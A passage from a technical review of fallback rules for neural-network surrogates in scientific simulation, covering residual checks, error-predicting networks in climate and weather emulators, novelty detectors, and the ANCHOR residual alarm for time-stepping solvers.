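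Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between residual and error to the direction that the equation shrinks most, which it shrinks further as viscosity falls or the Helmholtz wave number rises. This explanation is incomplete, because the same reversal in ranking appears for Poisson's equation on a unit square, which has a stability constant of only about 0.05. There, the neural operator has a residual of 698 and an error of 1.8 percent, while PCFM has a residual of 21.5 and an error of 82 percent. The linear Helmholtz test also used a wave number of 1, far from the first resonance at about 4.4. In all these problems, the factors relating error to residual differ enough between broad errors and fine ripples to reverse a ranking.

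Lowering the residual did help in milder conditions. In the Navier–Stokes test, where the flow is less turbulent, test-time optimisation cut the error from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. Doubling the viscosity of the Kolmogorov flow, which makes it smoother, raised the neural operator's error to 35 percent, while test-time optimisation had an error of 4.7 percent. In a flow with lower viscosity, a method that applies a linearised correction after every time step reduced the residual at each step but not the error, which built up until the calculation diverged.

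These results compare different methods, whereas a fallback rule has to compare cases within one method. A single network may make similar kinds of error on most inputs, and its residual can then rank those inputs well by error. But the results do suggest caution about using the same residual both to improve a prediction and to judge it, because an optimiser that shrinks the residual removes the errors that affect it strongly and leaves those that barely affect it.

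Jiang and colleagues started the Error-Conditioned Neural Solver from points whose initial residuals spanned seven orders of magnitude. All the runs ended at about the same residual, but their errors differed. If the solver kept correcting after the residual had levelled off, the error began to rise again. By then the residual no longer indicated which answers were better.

Even so, the residual field helped the network a great deal. When the team replaced it with zeros, the repeated corrections stopped improving the solution. The formula *e* = *A*⁻¹*r* explains why. For a linear problem, the complete residual field determines the error exactly, but reducing the field to a single size loses most of that information. Even with the field, the network is slower than the numerical solver on some problems. The Error-Conditioned Neural Solver took 0.10 seconds for a Helmholtz case that the numerical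 solver finished in 0.04. For the Kolmogorov flow, it took 0.43 seconds and the numerical solver took 15.5, while test-time optimisation took 73 seconds, almost five times as long as the numerical solver.

### Error against the solver and error against the equation

The percentages in the previous table measure distance from a numerical solver's answer, so they leave out the solver's own errors. Patel's wave test shows how much of those errors a surrogate inherits by measuring how much a trained network shrinks and shifts a single wave in one time step. Patel trained one network on each of two numerical schemes for simple advection, in which a profile should travel at constant speed without changing shape. The upwind scheme damps short waves, and the Crank–Nicolson scheme preserves their height but moves them too slowly.

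The networks copied both flaws. The exact equation preserves the full height of the shorter waves, while the upwind scheme keeps on average 0.395 of it per step. The network trained on upwind data also kept 0.395. The difference between the two networks was more than 99.8 percent of the difference between the two schemes. A Fourier neural operator gave the same result, although it learned the exact motion almost perfectly when Patel trained it on exact data. On Burgers' equation, the networks were 5 to 27 times closer to the scheme they were trained on than to a more accurate reference solver.

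The errors a residual check can detect depend on the formula used to compute the residual. In Patel's advection test, the upwind scheme replaces each grid value with the average of itself and its left neighbour, so a wave four cells long loses 29 percent of its height at every step. A network that imitates the scheme perfectly has no error against the solver, and no residual if the program evaluates the equation with the same upwind formula. Its prediction is still 29 percent off the exact solution after one step. If the program uses a more accurate formula, both the network's prediction and the solver's own answer have large residuals. Residuals on coarse grids therefore often have a floor that even a surrogate matching its solver exactly can't get below.

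A program should therefore compute the residual with a formula that matches the error the user cares about. The solver's own formula suits a user who would accept the solver's answer, since fallback would return that same answer. A user who wants the exact solution needs a more accurate formula, and also needs to know how far the fallback's answer is from the exact solution. Singh and colleagues' residual-based estimates are meant to measure the distance from the exact solution, apart from the errors of linearising the equation and computing on a grid.

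Musah measured the reference solver's own error by choosing a solution in advance, working out which source term would make it exact, and running the solver on that problem. As the grid grew from 51 to 205 points across, the error fell from 0.027 to 0.0014, at close to the rate that theory predicts. The test used a viscosity of 1, but the benchmark used 0.02, where the flow is harder to compute. The test therefore confirms that the solver's formulas are correct, but does not measure its error on the benchmark.

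## Climate models: returning to the original physics scheme column by column

Climate models divide the atmosphere into vertical columns, usually 50 to 200 kilometres wide. A thunderstorm is only a few kilometres across, so the model cannot simulate it directly and instead estimates its average effect on the column from the temperature, humidity and wind there. Such an estimate is called a parameterisation, or scheme. Separate schemes handle convection (the rising of warm, moist air), radiation and other processes too small for the grid. In the climate model of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, these schemes took about 70 percent of the computing time, according to Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008), in *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*.

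Some researchers train a neural network to copy an existing physics scheme, which saves computing time. Others train it on a much finer simulation, hoping to make it more accurate than the existing scheme. In both cases the rest of the climate model still solves its usual equations, and the original scheme remains in the code. The model can therefore use either the network or the original scheme in each column at each time step.

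A network's errors can build up during a simulation because its output changes the column, and the changed column becomes its next input. If a network heats one layer of air by 0.1 degrees a day too much, the layer will be 3 degrees too warm after a month unless other processes cool it. The column may then be warmer than any in the training data, and the network's errors are likely to be larger on such columns. A network can therefore score well on stored columns and still ruin a simulation, as happened in the star simulation described earlier.

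The residual is of little help here because a scheme is a direct formula, *Y* = *M*(*X*), which turns a column *X* into heating rates *Y*. Comparing a network's answer with *M*(*X*) gives the error itself, but a program that has run the scheme no longer needs the network. It takes less computation to check whether the network conserves heat and water, which convection can move around a column but should not create. This check uses totals for the whole column, so it misses errors where the network puts the right amount of heat at the wrong height. Most work on climate models therefore uses warning signals learned from data.

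### A second network that predicts the error

Krasnopolsky and colleagues emulated the scheme that computes how sunlight heats each layer of air. Their emulator, a small network with more than 200 inputs and about 50 outputs, ran about 20 times faster than the original. Simulations of 50 years with learned radiation schemes were almost identical to those with the original schemes. A few very large errors remained on columns that the training data hardly covered. The team argued that no training set can reach every "far corner" of a space with hundreds of dimensions.

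Their remedy, a compound parameterisation, combines the original scheme, the emulator and a quality check. The check is a second network that uses the same inputs as the emulator to predict the emulator's root-mean-square error over all layers of the column. To train it, the team ran the emulator and the original scheme on the same columns and used the difference as the target. During a simulation, the climate model evaluates this error network first. If the predicted error in heating rate is at most 0.5 K/day, the model uses the emulator. Otherwise it runs the original scheme and saves the input and output for retraining the emulator.

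The predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87 on more than 100,000 columns that neither network had trained on. The next table gives the errors in heating rate over a separate test year, in K/day.

| | Emulator alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, all layers | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Root-mean-square error, lowest layer | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Most negative error | −46.1 | −9.2 |
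| Most positive error | 13.6 | 9.5 |

In this test, the program returned less than 1 percent of the columns to the original physics scheme, which lowered the mean squared error by roughly a fifth. Returning a random 1 percent would have lowered it by about 1 percent, so the signal identified columns with unusually large errors.

The error network also missed some large errors. This climate model has 26 layers, so an error of −9.2 K/day in one layer means a root-mean-square error of at least 1.8 K/day for the whole column, more than three times the threshold. The emulator's output was still used for that column, so the error network must have predicted an error below the threshold.

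The team chose a threshold of 0.5 K/day, close to the mean error plus two standard deviations, after running 50-year simulations with different thresholds. This value stopped errors from building up while keeping nearly all of the emulator's speed. In the run without fallback, the emulator's error doubled from about 0.07 to 0.14 K/day between the 24th and 25th years, and the error network predicted the rise. With fallback switched on, the rise disappeared. At most steps, the program returned 0.05 to 0.1 percent of grid points to the original scheme, and the share was always below about 0.6 percent, so the radiation scheme stayed about 20 times faster than the original.

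Krasnopolsky and colleagues also considered simple physical and statistical tests of the emulator's output, like those weather services use to screen observations. They rejected these tests because they raised too many false alarms.

The error network can't be used to correct the emulator's errors because it predicts only their size, not their sign or the layers where they occur. The team argued that removing the errors at their source would require a systematic study of a space with around a thousand dimensions, which fallback avoids. They also noted that the original scheme has jumps and inconsistencies of its own, so the emulator's output may sometimes be smoother and physically better where the two differ.

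### Running the calculation backwards

The same team tested a different signal in a model of ocean waves. Waves of different lengths exchange energy, and calculating this exchange exactly takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as everything else in the wave model. An emulator was about 100,000 times faster, but in the running model its errors accumulated until the waves no longer resembled the training data. After 24 hours of simulated strong wind, the waves had failed to grow.

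The emulator turns an input *X* into an output *Y*. To check it, an inverse network, trained on the same pairs with the roles swapped, turns *Y* back into an estimate *X*′. Within the training regime *X*′ is close to *X*, but outside it may not be. When the gap between *X* and *X*′ exceeds a threshold, the program runs the exact calculation instead. The gap was strongly correlated with the emulator's error, including its largest errors. With the check in place, the waves grew realistically, and stricter thresholds brought them closer to the exact result.

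This was a preliminary test on a simple case, steady wind over a uniform sea, with about 5,000 training examples. Stricter thresholds hand over more cases to the exact calculation, which is so slow that handing over one case in a thousand would make the whole calculation about 100 times slower than using the emulator alone. The method also requires different inputs to give different outputs. Many schemes don't meet this condition because they return zero whenever the process they describe is absent, and no network can recover the input from a zero.

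### Radiation in a weather model

*Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (Song, Roh and Park, 2021), from the Korea Meteorological Administration, applied the compound parameterisation to a weather model's radiation scheme and compared two warning signals. One was an error network like that of Krasnopolsky and colleagues. The other was cloud fraction, the share of a grid cell that cloud covers, because clouds make radiation hard to predict. In tests that included extreme floods, neither signal was best in every mode of use, but the version with cloud fraction reached the lowest error. Fallback added considerable computing time, which the team offset by calling the radiation scheme less often, so radiation remained 60 times faster than with the original scheme.

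The success of cloud fraction suggests that a physical quantity already in the model can be as good a trigger as a second network, if experts know where the emulator is inaccurate. Cloud fraction also needs no training data, so it can't fail by extrapolating. But it measures how hard a column is to emulate, and would not reveal that a clear-sky column is unlike anything in the emulator's training data.

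Weather services update their models often, and an update can change the emulator's inputs. Song and Kim (2022), in *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance of neural network radiation*, tested a radiation emulator in an idealised simulation with 14 schemes for cloud droplets and ice that were not used in its training. Errors were 8.6 to 41.3 percent higher than with the scheme used in training, and the compound parameterisation reduced them by 26.5 to 50.4 percent. Kim and Park (2024) reported that, as of January 2024, the Korean agency was still assessing its emulator for operational use.

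### Switching off a learned correction

An error network needs examples of the emulator's errors. A novelty detector needs only the training inputs, and flags any input that looks unlike them. Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, used one in a climate model with columns about 200 kilometres wide. Here the network does not replace a scheme. It adds a correction that pushes the coarse model towards a simulation on a 3-kilometre grid:

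rate of change = physics + switch × learned correction

The switch is 1 when the column resembles the training data and 0 when it does not. The fallback is the uncorrected coarse model, which needs no extra computation but is less accurate than the same model with a good correction.

The team compared two detectors. The simpler one, a min-max box, records the lowest and highest value of each variable in the training data and flags any column with a value outside its range. Because it checks each variable separately, it can miss unfamiliar combinations. If the training data contain only columns that are warm at both of two heights or cold at both, the box still accepts one that is warm at the first and cold at the second.

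The other detector, a one-class support vector machine, compares the new column with a small set of stored columns:

score = sum over stored columns of weight × exp(−*γ* × squared distance to that column)

A column's score is high if it is close to several stored columns and near zero if it is far from all of them. Training selects at most one in 10,000 training columns to store and sets their weights. The team set *γ*, which determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, to 4/79, where 79 is the number of temperatures per column. A new column's similarity to a stored one is then exp(−1), or 0.37, if they differ by half a scaled unit at every height, and exp(−4), or 0.02, if they differ by a whole unit. The cutoff was the lowest score of any training column, so the detector accepted all the training data.

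The runs lasted a simulated year. The table gives their errors against the fine simulation, after averaging over time.

| Run | Columns without correction | Temperature (K) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Water vapour (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned correction | 100% | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Temperature and humidity corrected | 0% | 1.86 | 1.43 | 3.31 |
| Winds corrected too (crashed after 38 days) | 0% | 2.43 | 3.39 | 5.33 |
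| Winds corrected too, min-max box | 35.7% | 5.15 | 3.57 | 10.14 |
| Winds corrected too, support vector machine on temperature | 40.0% | 1.58 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Winds corrected too, support vector machine on temperature and humidity | 50.7% | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.37 |

Before the crash, the upper air near the equator had warmed steadily. The min-max box detected the warming only after temperatures had left the recorded range. It then switched off the correction in nearly every equatorial column, which prevented a crash but left the air too warm. The support vector machine flagged the first unusual columns early enough to stop the warming, so the correction could stay on near the equator for much of the year.

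The team later found that its code had applied the wind corrections upside down, giving the lowest layer the correction meant for the highest. With the bug fixed and the corrections fading out gradually near the top of the atmosphere, the model no longer crashed, even without a detector. The min-max box now flagged only 0.6 percent of columns and made little difference. The support vector machine on temperature and humidity flagged 21 percent. It left the error in low-level temperature unchanged at 1.3 K but cut the error in upper-air temperature from 3.3 to 1.2 K and the error in water vapour from 3.4 to 2.4 kg/m². These figures are averages over four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the detector helped the worst of the four most.

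The first experiment therefore partly measured how well a detector limits the damage from a programming mistake. The detector did this without anyone knowing about the mistake, which counts in its favour. But it deferred half the columns to the original scheme, which was itself a sign that something was wrong with the correction, and the good results hid the problem. The detector is also slow, and it roughly doubled the time per step in the fixed version.

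### Blending by predicted error

Switching outright between two schemes can produce abrupt differences between neighbouring columns. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, blended the schemes gradually instead. Their network computes convection in the climate model ICON but was trained on data from a different climate model, which runs a small storm simulation inside every column. The inputs it receives in ICON therefore differ somewhat from its training data.

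The network returns the heating, moistening and rainfall of a column, together with a prediction of its own error. During training, a term in the objective penalises the gap between predicted and actual error, so there is no need for a separate error network. In the running model, the program finds the percentage of held-back training cases that had a lower predicted error than the current column. This percentage, *q*, sets the network's share of the result:

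weight = 1 − (*q* − *p*₀) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1

result = weight × network + (1 − weight) × conventional scheme

With *p*₀ at 10 and *p*₁ at 60, a column at the 10th percentile or below uses only the network's output. A column at the 35th percentile uses equal parts of both schemes, and one at the 60th or above uses only the conventional scheme. Both schemes run in every column, and the model ran about half as fast as with the conventional scheme alone, so any benefit has to be in accuracy.

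In one-year runs, the blend had an error of 0.39 mm/day in average rainfall by latitude, compared with 0.49 for the conventional scheme and 0.60 for a network alone. Heuer and colleagues chose these two percentiles because they gave the lowest error on this measure of the many settings they tried, so some of the advantage comes from the selection. Unlike the network run alone, the network in the blend was also trained with a penalty for violating conservation laws, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of blending.

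The 20-year runs, covering 1979 to 1998, are a harder test. At first the simulations became unstable after one and a half to three years. Heuer and colleagues then retrained the networks with random noise added to their inputs, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes, and the runs lasted the full 20 years. The retrained network also lasted 20 years without any blending, so the noise made the model stable, not the fallback. The blend's rainfall error was 0.380 mm/day, almost the same as the conventional scheme's 0.382, while the network alone had 0.459. The blend's average surface temperature was 0.26 K too cold and the conventional scheme's was 0.5 K too warm, but the conventional scheme did better on some other measures.

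The network's average weight in ICON gives reason to doubt the warning signal. The weight averaged 0.67, but it would have averaged 0.35 if predicted errors had been distributed as they were in the held-back data. Predicted errors were therefore lower in ICON than in the model that supplied the training data. ICON's columns may be easier on average, but the 20-year results led Heuer and colleagues to suggest that the network may be too confident outside its training regime. They expect the weight to fall in a warmer climate, which would return more of the work to the conventional scheme, although the weight rose when conditions changed with the move to ICON.

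### Predicting errors in a warmer climate

An error predictor is also a learned model, trained on a particular range of conditions. Krasnopolsky and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.87 on columns of the same kind as the training data, although they gave climate change as one reason for the design.

*Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to such signals when the climate changes. The team trained neural networks to emulate schemes for gravity waves, which are ripples in the air that storms, weather fronts and mountains set off and that slow the winds high above. They trained the networks on six years of a simulated pre-industrial climate, then tested them on stored columns from a simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface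 4 degrees warmer.

The warning signal was the spread among 1,000 outputs for the same input from a network with built-in randomness. The randomness came from one of three sources: weights drawn from a probability distribution (a Bayesian network), units switched off at random (dropout), or a compressed random summary of the input (a variational autoencoder). In the pre-industrial climate, all three signals rose with the error over 60,000 columns, and a user could have set a threshold on any of them.

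In the warmer climate, the signals from the Bayesian and dropout networks still matched the error well for waves from fronts. But for waves from storms, the same signal value went with a much larger error than before, and Sun and colleagues describe these two networks as "confidently wrong". A threshold set in the old climate would have accepted much worse predictions than the user intended. The variational autoencoder did better because its signal rose noticeably in the new climate.

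The accuracy of a standard network without random variation shows the same contrast. The table gives its R² on the stored columns.

| Waves | Pre-industrial climate | Warmer climate |
|---|---|---|
| From fronts | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| From storms | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| From storms, strongest 0.1 percent | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Sun and colleagues traced the difference to the inputs. They measured how far outlying columns lay from the centre of the training data, allowing for correlations between variables. For the heating that storms release, which drives the storm waves, this distance was 3.6 times as large in the warmer climate. For the corresponding front input, the ratio was only 1.1. Measuring the distance on these heating inputs would thus have flagged the failure that two of the three error signals missed. Measuring it on temperature would have raised false alarms, because the front network's temperature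 inputs moved further from the training data than the storm network's, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, yet the front network stayed accurate.

Retraining one layer of the storm network on a single month of data from the warmer climate, about 1 percent of the original amount, raised its R² from 0.79 to 0.91. For the strongest waves, R² rose from 0.36 to 0.51, and to 0.68 when the team gave rare, strong waves more weight in training. This supports the plan of Krasnopolsky and colleagues to retrain the emulator on the columns that fallback sends to the original scheme. But if the error network wrongly predicts a small error for a column, that column never goes to the original scheme and never enters the new training data. Sending a small random sample of columns to the original scheme as well would reveal such cases.

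Those tests used stored columns, so the predictions did not affect later inputs. Lin, Bhouri and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations*, put networks into a running model of a planet covered by ocean. They trained 330 networks of each of four designs on one climate, then ran them without any fallback in a climate with a sea surface 4 degrees warmer. Depending on the design, only 4.5 to 23 percent of the simulations lasted the full year.

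The design with the fewest surviving networks described moisture by the amount of water vapour, which rises beyond the training range in a warmer climate. The other three used relative humidity, the vapour as a share of what the air can hold, which changes much less with warming. Among the surviving networks from those three designs, error in the original climate only weakly predicted error in the warmer one (R² of 0.4 for temperature and 0.25 for humidity), so a developer could not have reliably picked the best network for the warmer climate by testing in the original one.

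Lin and colleagues conclude that training on several climates is still necessary. Bretherton, who co-authored the novelty detection work, reports that corrections trained on simulations with sea surfaces from 4 degrees colder to 8 degrees warmer improved temperature and rainfall patterns by 10 to 30 percent in all those climates. Training on several climates avoids extrapolation as long as the simulations cover the climates that matter.

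### Weather models with no scheme to return to

Some learned weather models, such as Pangu-Weather, GenCast and FourCastNet, replace the entire physics-based model. They take the state of the global atmosphere, return its state some hours later, and then repeat the step on their own output. They have no separate columns or schemes, so a program cannot switch only the doubtful part of a forecast back to the original physics. The only fallback is a complete forecast from a physics-based model.

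We therefore need to know which events such a network cannot handle. Studies disagree on how well AI models forecast record-breaking weather, and tests on local records do not show how a network would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. Researchers call such a storm a gray swan, which *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines as a plausible extreme event that nobody has observed. Since real gray swans are unavailable for testing, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created artificial ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all cyclones of category 3 and above from FourCastNet's training data, retrained it, and tested it on storms of category 5, the highest.

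The retrained network forecast ordinary weather about as well as one trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately, and its general test score did not reveal this failure. When the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, which suggests that it had learned from similar storms in other oceans. It could not learn this way about a storm stronger than any on record, because no ocean has a recorded example.

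Unusual storm behaviour can cause errors in a learned model's forecast even when the storm's strength does not. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than them on rare tracks with a sudden turn, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

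*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, newer networks that forecast a range of outcomes, on 178 observed tropical cyclones. The operational AI models beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. The range of storm strengths in the AI forecasts stayed close to that of ERA5, even after further training on more detailed data from the European centre. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied most of the training data, has a fairly coarse grid and understates the winds of the strongest storms, so a network can match its training data and still forecast such storms as too weak.

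This evaluation did not change the networks' training data, so it does not repeat the test in which strong storms were removed from the data. Hakim and Agrawal offer a way to simulate stronger storms. Using a weather model that can compute how each change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, they slightly adjusted the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) until the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's, which indicates a much stronger storm. They propose using such storms as synthetic training data, though their value depends on how well the weather model simulates a storm that has never happened.

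## Time-stepping simulations: a residual alarm that calls the solver

When a network replaces the solver in a time-stepping simulation, its output at each step becomes its input at the next, as in the climate models above, so an error at one step affects every later step.

Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a factor *L* and that the network adds a new error of size *r*. Starting from an exact state, the error is *r* after one step, *Lr* + *r* after two, and *L*²*r* + *Lr* + *r* after three. After *n* steps the total is

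error = *r* × (*L*ⁿ − 1) / (*L* − 1)

With *L* = 1.1 and *r* = 0.001, the error passes 1 at step 49. If *r* is measured relative to the solution's size, the error is then as large as the solution. Halving the error per step would delay this only to step 56, because the error doubles about every seven steps. Lowering *L* to 1.05 instead would delay it to step 81.

When *L* is 1, the error grows by *r* per step. When *L* is below 1, the error levels off at *r* / (1 − *L*). Heat conduction behaves this way because it evens out differences between two states. A wave without friction preserves those differences, and a chaotic system enlarges them.

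When the solver takes over from the network, it starts from the network's last state. It adds almost no new error, but each of its steps still multiplies the inherited error by *L*. The table shows the result of 50 network steps with *r* = 0.001, followed by 10 perfect solver steps.

| *L* | Example | Error after 50 network steps | Error after 10 solver steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Heat conduction | 0.010 | 0.003 |
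| 1 | Wave without friction | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | Chaotic system | 1.16 | 3.02 |

Switching to the solver mid-run therefore removes errors inherited from earlier steps only if the equation itself shrinks errors. *Selective boundary condition reduction via learned error gating* (2026), which describes a method for choosing between a full and a simplified boundary condition, lists this as an open problem for switching during a run.

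A network can also have a larger *L* than the equation it imitates. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, tested Fourier neural operators on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. Nearby solutions of a chaotic equation move apart at a typical rate, the Lyapunov exponent. In every configuration, the network's error grew faster than this rate, typically by a factor of a few, so chaos alone doesn't explain the growth.

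The star simulation of Thümmler and Kuroda is closer to the case where *L* is 1. In the gated run described earlier, the density error stayed below 0.2 percent for about 600 steps and then grew linearly. In another experiment, taking one true solver step after every 50 network steps did not delay the crash. A training penalty that makes the network less sensitive to its own previous output, which amounts to lowering *L*, extended the runs by about 36 percent without changing single-step accuracy.

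Single-step accuracy poorly predicted how long a run would last. Two saved versions of one network differed by 3 percent in one-step error, but one lasted 56 steps and the other 397. A developer therefore can't tell in advance when a run will go wrong, and needs a signal during the run.

### The ANCHOR alarm

Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, use the residual to decide whether a network or a solver computes the next steps. Their network predicts the field's rate of change, and an ordinary time-stepping formula turns that rate into the next state. At each step, the program does the following:

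1. It advances the field *u* with the network.
2. It computes the residual of the equation and divides its size by the size of the field, which gives the normalised residual, ‖*r*‖ / ‖*u*‖.
3. It updates a running average: new average = *a* × normalised residual + (1 − *a*) × old average.
4. It compares the average with a threshold that falls over time: threshold = *m* × e^(−*m*) × e^(−*γt*), where *m* is the largest absolute value in the initial field.
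5. If the average exceeds the threshold, the solver computes a fixed number of steps, for example ten, and then the network resumes.

The division in step 2 matters because Roy and colleagues study dissipative systems, in which the field decays over time. The raw residual shrinks with the field, even when the relative error is growing.

The average in step 3 includes earlier steps in the signal. A residual measures only how much the latest step violates the equation, while the true error also includes error accumulated from earlier steps. In one run of the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, the correlation with the true error was 0.744 for the raw residual, 0.910 for the normalised residual and 0.997 for the average.

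The setting *a* determines how quickly the average responds to changes in the residual. After a sudden change, the average takes seven steps to move halfway to the new level when *a* is 0.1, and almost 700 when *a* is 0.001. The simulations that used 0.001 had only 150 to 200 steps, so their average was close to a running total of the residuals multiplied by 0.001.

The falling threshold in step 4 compensates for the alarm reacting too slowly late in a run. For Burgers' equation, the threshold started at 0.12 and, with *γ* = 2, fell to 0.016 by the end. When the threshold stayed at 0.12 throughout, the alarm called the solver late and the error reached higher peaks.

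The threshold formula also depends on the units of the field. For heat conduction, raising the temperature peak from 1 to 100 leaves the normalised residual unchanged but lowers the starting threshold from 0.37 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴², which would keep the solver running permanently. A user therefore has to rescale the field first, and even then the threshold does not correspond to any particular error.

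### Results on six equations

Roy and colleagues ran each simulation for two to three times the period covered by the training data. The next table gives the network's average error without correction, the correlation between the alarm's average and the true error in an example run, and the effect of the solver calls with *γ* = 3. The speed-ups over the solver alone come from separate timings of two runs per equation, some with a different *γ*.

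| Equation | Test period / training period | Network's average error | Correlation | Solver calls | Reduction in peak error | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 1D | 2 | 1.8% | 0.991 | 1 | 35% | 0.7–1.0 |
| Burgers, 2D | 3 | 13.0% | 0.990 | 4 | 80% | 1.6–1.9 |
| Allen–Cahn, 2D | 3 | 16.2% | 0.994 | 2 | 22% | 3.1–3.2 |
| Cahn–Hilliard, 2D | 3 | 5.8% | 0.986 | 3 | 86% | 1.4–1.5 |
| Navier–Stokes, 2D | 2 | 6.4% | 0.985 | 3 | 69% | 1.8 |
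| Heat, 3D | 3 | 6.6% | 0.987 | 2 | 47% | 2.5–2.6 |

Combining the network with the solver loses most of the network's speed. For the Navier–Stokes equations, the network alone was about 1,700 times faster than the solver, and the combination was 1.8 times faster. Two ten-step solver calls would cover only 13 percent of the 150 steps, but the run took 55 percent of the solver's time. Roy and colleagues report that computing the residual adds significant computation for the Navier–Stokes and Cahn–Hilliard equations. Yet they list only 0.1 seconds for the error estimator in a run of more than 800 seconds, so the timings do not fully explain the gap.

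A higher *γ* lowers the threshold faster, which should mean more solver calls and smaller errors. Raising *γ* from 3 to 20 had this effect for all six equations. For Allen–Cahn, calls rose from two to eight and the reduction in peak error rose from 22 to 57 percent. Eight calls of ten steps each would have the solver compute 80 of the 100 steps. However, raising *γ* from 1 to 3 led to fewer calls and a smaller error reduction for three of the six equations, so the effect of a given setting is hard to predict.

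The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Roy and colleagues compute them over time within a single run, where both the error and the average mostly rise. Any steadily rising quantity would correlate well with the error. For example, if the error grows with the square of time, elapsed time alone has a correlation of 0.97 with it. They also chose *a* by comparing the average with true errors, so tuning the alarm required solver data, although using it during a run does not.

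A fallback rule has to distinguish runs with large errors from runs with small errors at the same point in time, and correlations within runs do not measure this. A more direct test would compare ANCHOR with a schedule that makes the same number of solver calls at fixed intervals.

### What the error bound assumes

Roy and colleagues conclude that their method keeps the error bounded, and support this with a proof for heat conduction on a one-dimensional ring. In the notation above, *L* is 1 − *λ*Δ*t*, where Δ*t* is the time step and *λ* is the rate at which the equation damps its broadest error. The error recurrence becomes

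new error ≤ (1 − *λ*Δ*t*) × old error + Δ*t* × residual

The result requires *λ* to be positive and *λ*Δ*t* to be below 1. It also assumes that the network's error in the rate of change is bounded, and that the error and the running average have nearly settled when the alarm goes off. The error at that moment is then at most the threshold divided by *a* × *λ*.

Dividing by *a* makes this bound loose. On a ring of length 1 with diffusivity 1, *λ* is about 39.5, so a threshold of 0.12 gives a bound of 0.3 if *a* is 0.01, and 3 if *a* is 0.001. Roy and colleagues also give a rougher relation without the factor *a*, which would put the error at about 0.003.

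Under the same assumptions, the network's error would level off even without solver calls, at its largest error in the rate of change divided by *λ*. In the experiments, the uncorrected networks' errors were still growing when the runs ended. Either the runs were too short to reach the plateau, or the network's error in the rate of change grew once the simulation left the training regime. In the second case, the assumption that this error has a fixed limit fails when the alarm is needed.

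The bound also leaves out errors in the average temperature, because heat conduction on a ring conserves the total heat. If the network makes every point another 0.001 degrees too warm at each step, the ring is 0.1 degrees too warm after 100 steps, and solver steps will not remove that error. Roy and colleagues account for this with an extra term that sums the average residual over the whole run and can grow without limit.

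For chaotic and wave-like systems, the alarm may still detect that the network is violating the equation, but the solver cannot repair the state it starts from. Suppose the network has moved a wave crest a tenth of a wavelength too far. The solver then carries the misplaced crest forward with a residual of zero. Roy and colleagues describe an extension to such systems as conceptually straightforward, given suitable indicators and thresholds. But a better threshold would only start the solver earlier and would not remove the error that had already built up. Removing it would require going back to an earlier reliable state and recomputing the steps since then.

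The type of network also matters. With networks that predict the next state directly instead of its rate of change, solver calls lowered the error, but it kept growing over long runs.

### When to return to the network

ANCHOR returns to the network after a fixed number of solver steps, but the number needed depends on how fast the equation damps errors. On the ring with a diffusivity of 1 and a time step of 0.01, ten solver steps reduce the broadest error to 0.7 percent of its original size. With a diffusivity of 0.01, 96 percent of that error remains after ten steps, and halving it takes about 175. Finer errors fade faster, and at this lower diffusivity an error with five waves around the ring falls to 35 percent in ten steps.

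With *a* at 0.01, ten solver steps with no residual lower the running average by only about 10 percent, so the alarm may go off again soon after the network resumes unless the program resets the average.

An earlier method, *Residual-based physics-informed transfer learning* (2022), switches from the solver back to the network when the residual returns to the original solver's level. Before switching, it retrains the network on the latest three solver states, using 10 passes through the data compared with 5,000 in the original training. On average, 20 network steps alternated with 10 solver steps, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 3. *XRePIT* (2025) automates this cycle for air flows driven by heat. It kept long runs stable, adapted a network to new boundary conditions and extended the method from two to three dimensions.

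When the residual returns to the solver's level, the state obeys the equations again, but the simulation may still be off its original trajectory. Duraisamy recommends alternating network and solver steps for chaotic systems, because the solver restores the fine detail that networks represent badly. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, the energy in the finest waves was about a hundred million times too high, a ratio that is so large because the true energy there is almost zero. A solver damps these fine-scale errors quickly, but it cannot undo a large-scale error that chaos has already amplified.

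Solver steps may thus be enough for a user who wants realistic averages, but not for one who needs the state at a particular time. Duraisamy argues that the number of network steps between corrections should depend on the Lyapunov exponent, but leaves open whether the switching should follow a fixed schedule or an error signal.

### Learning when to call the simulator

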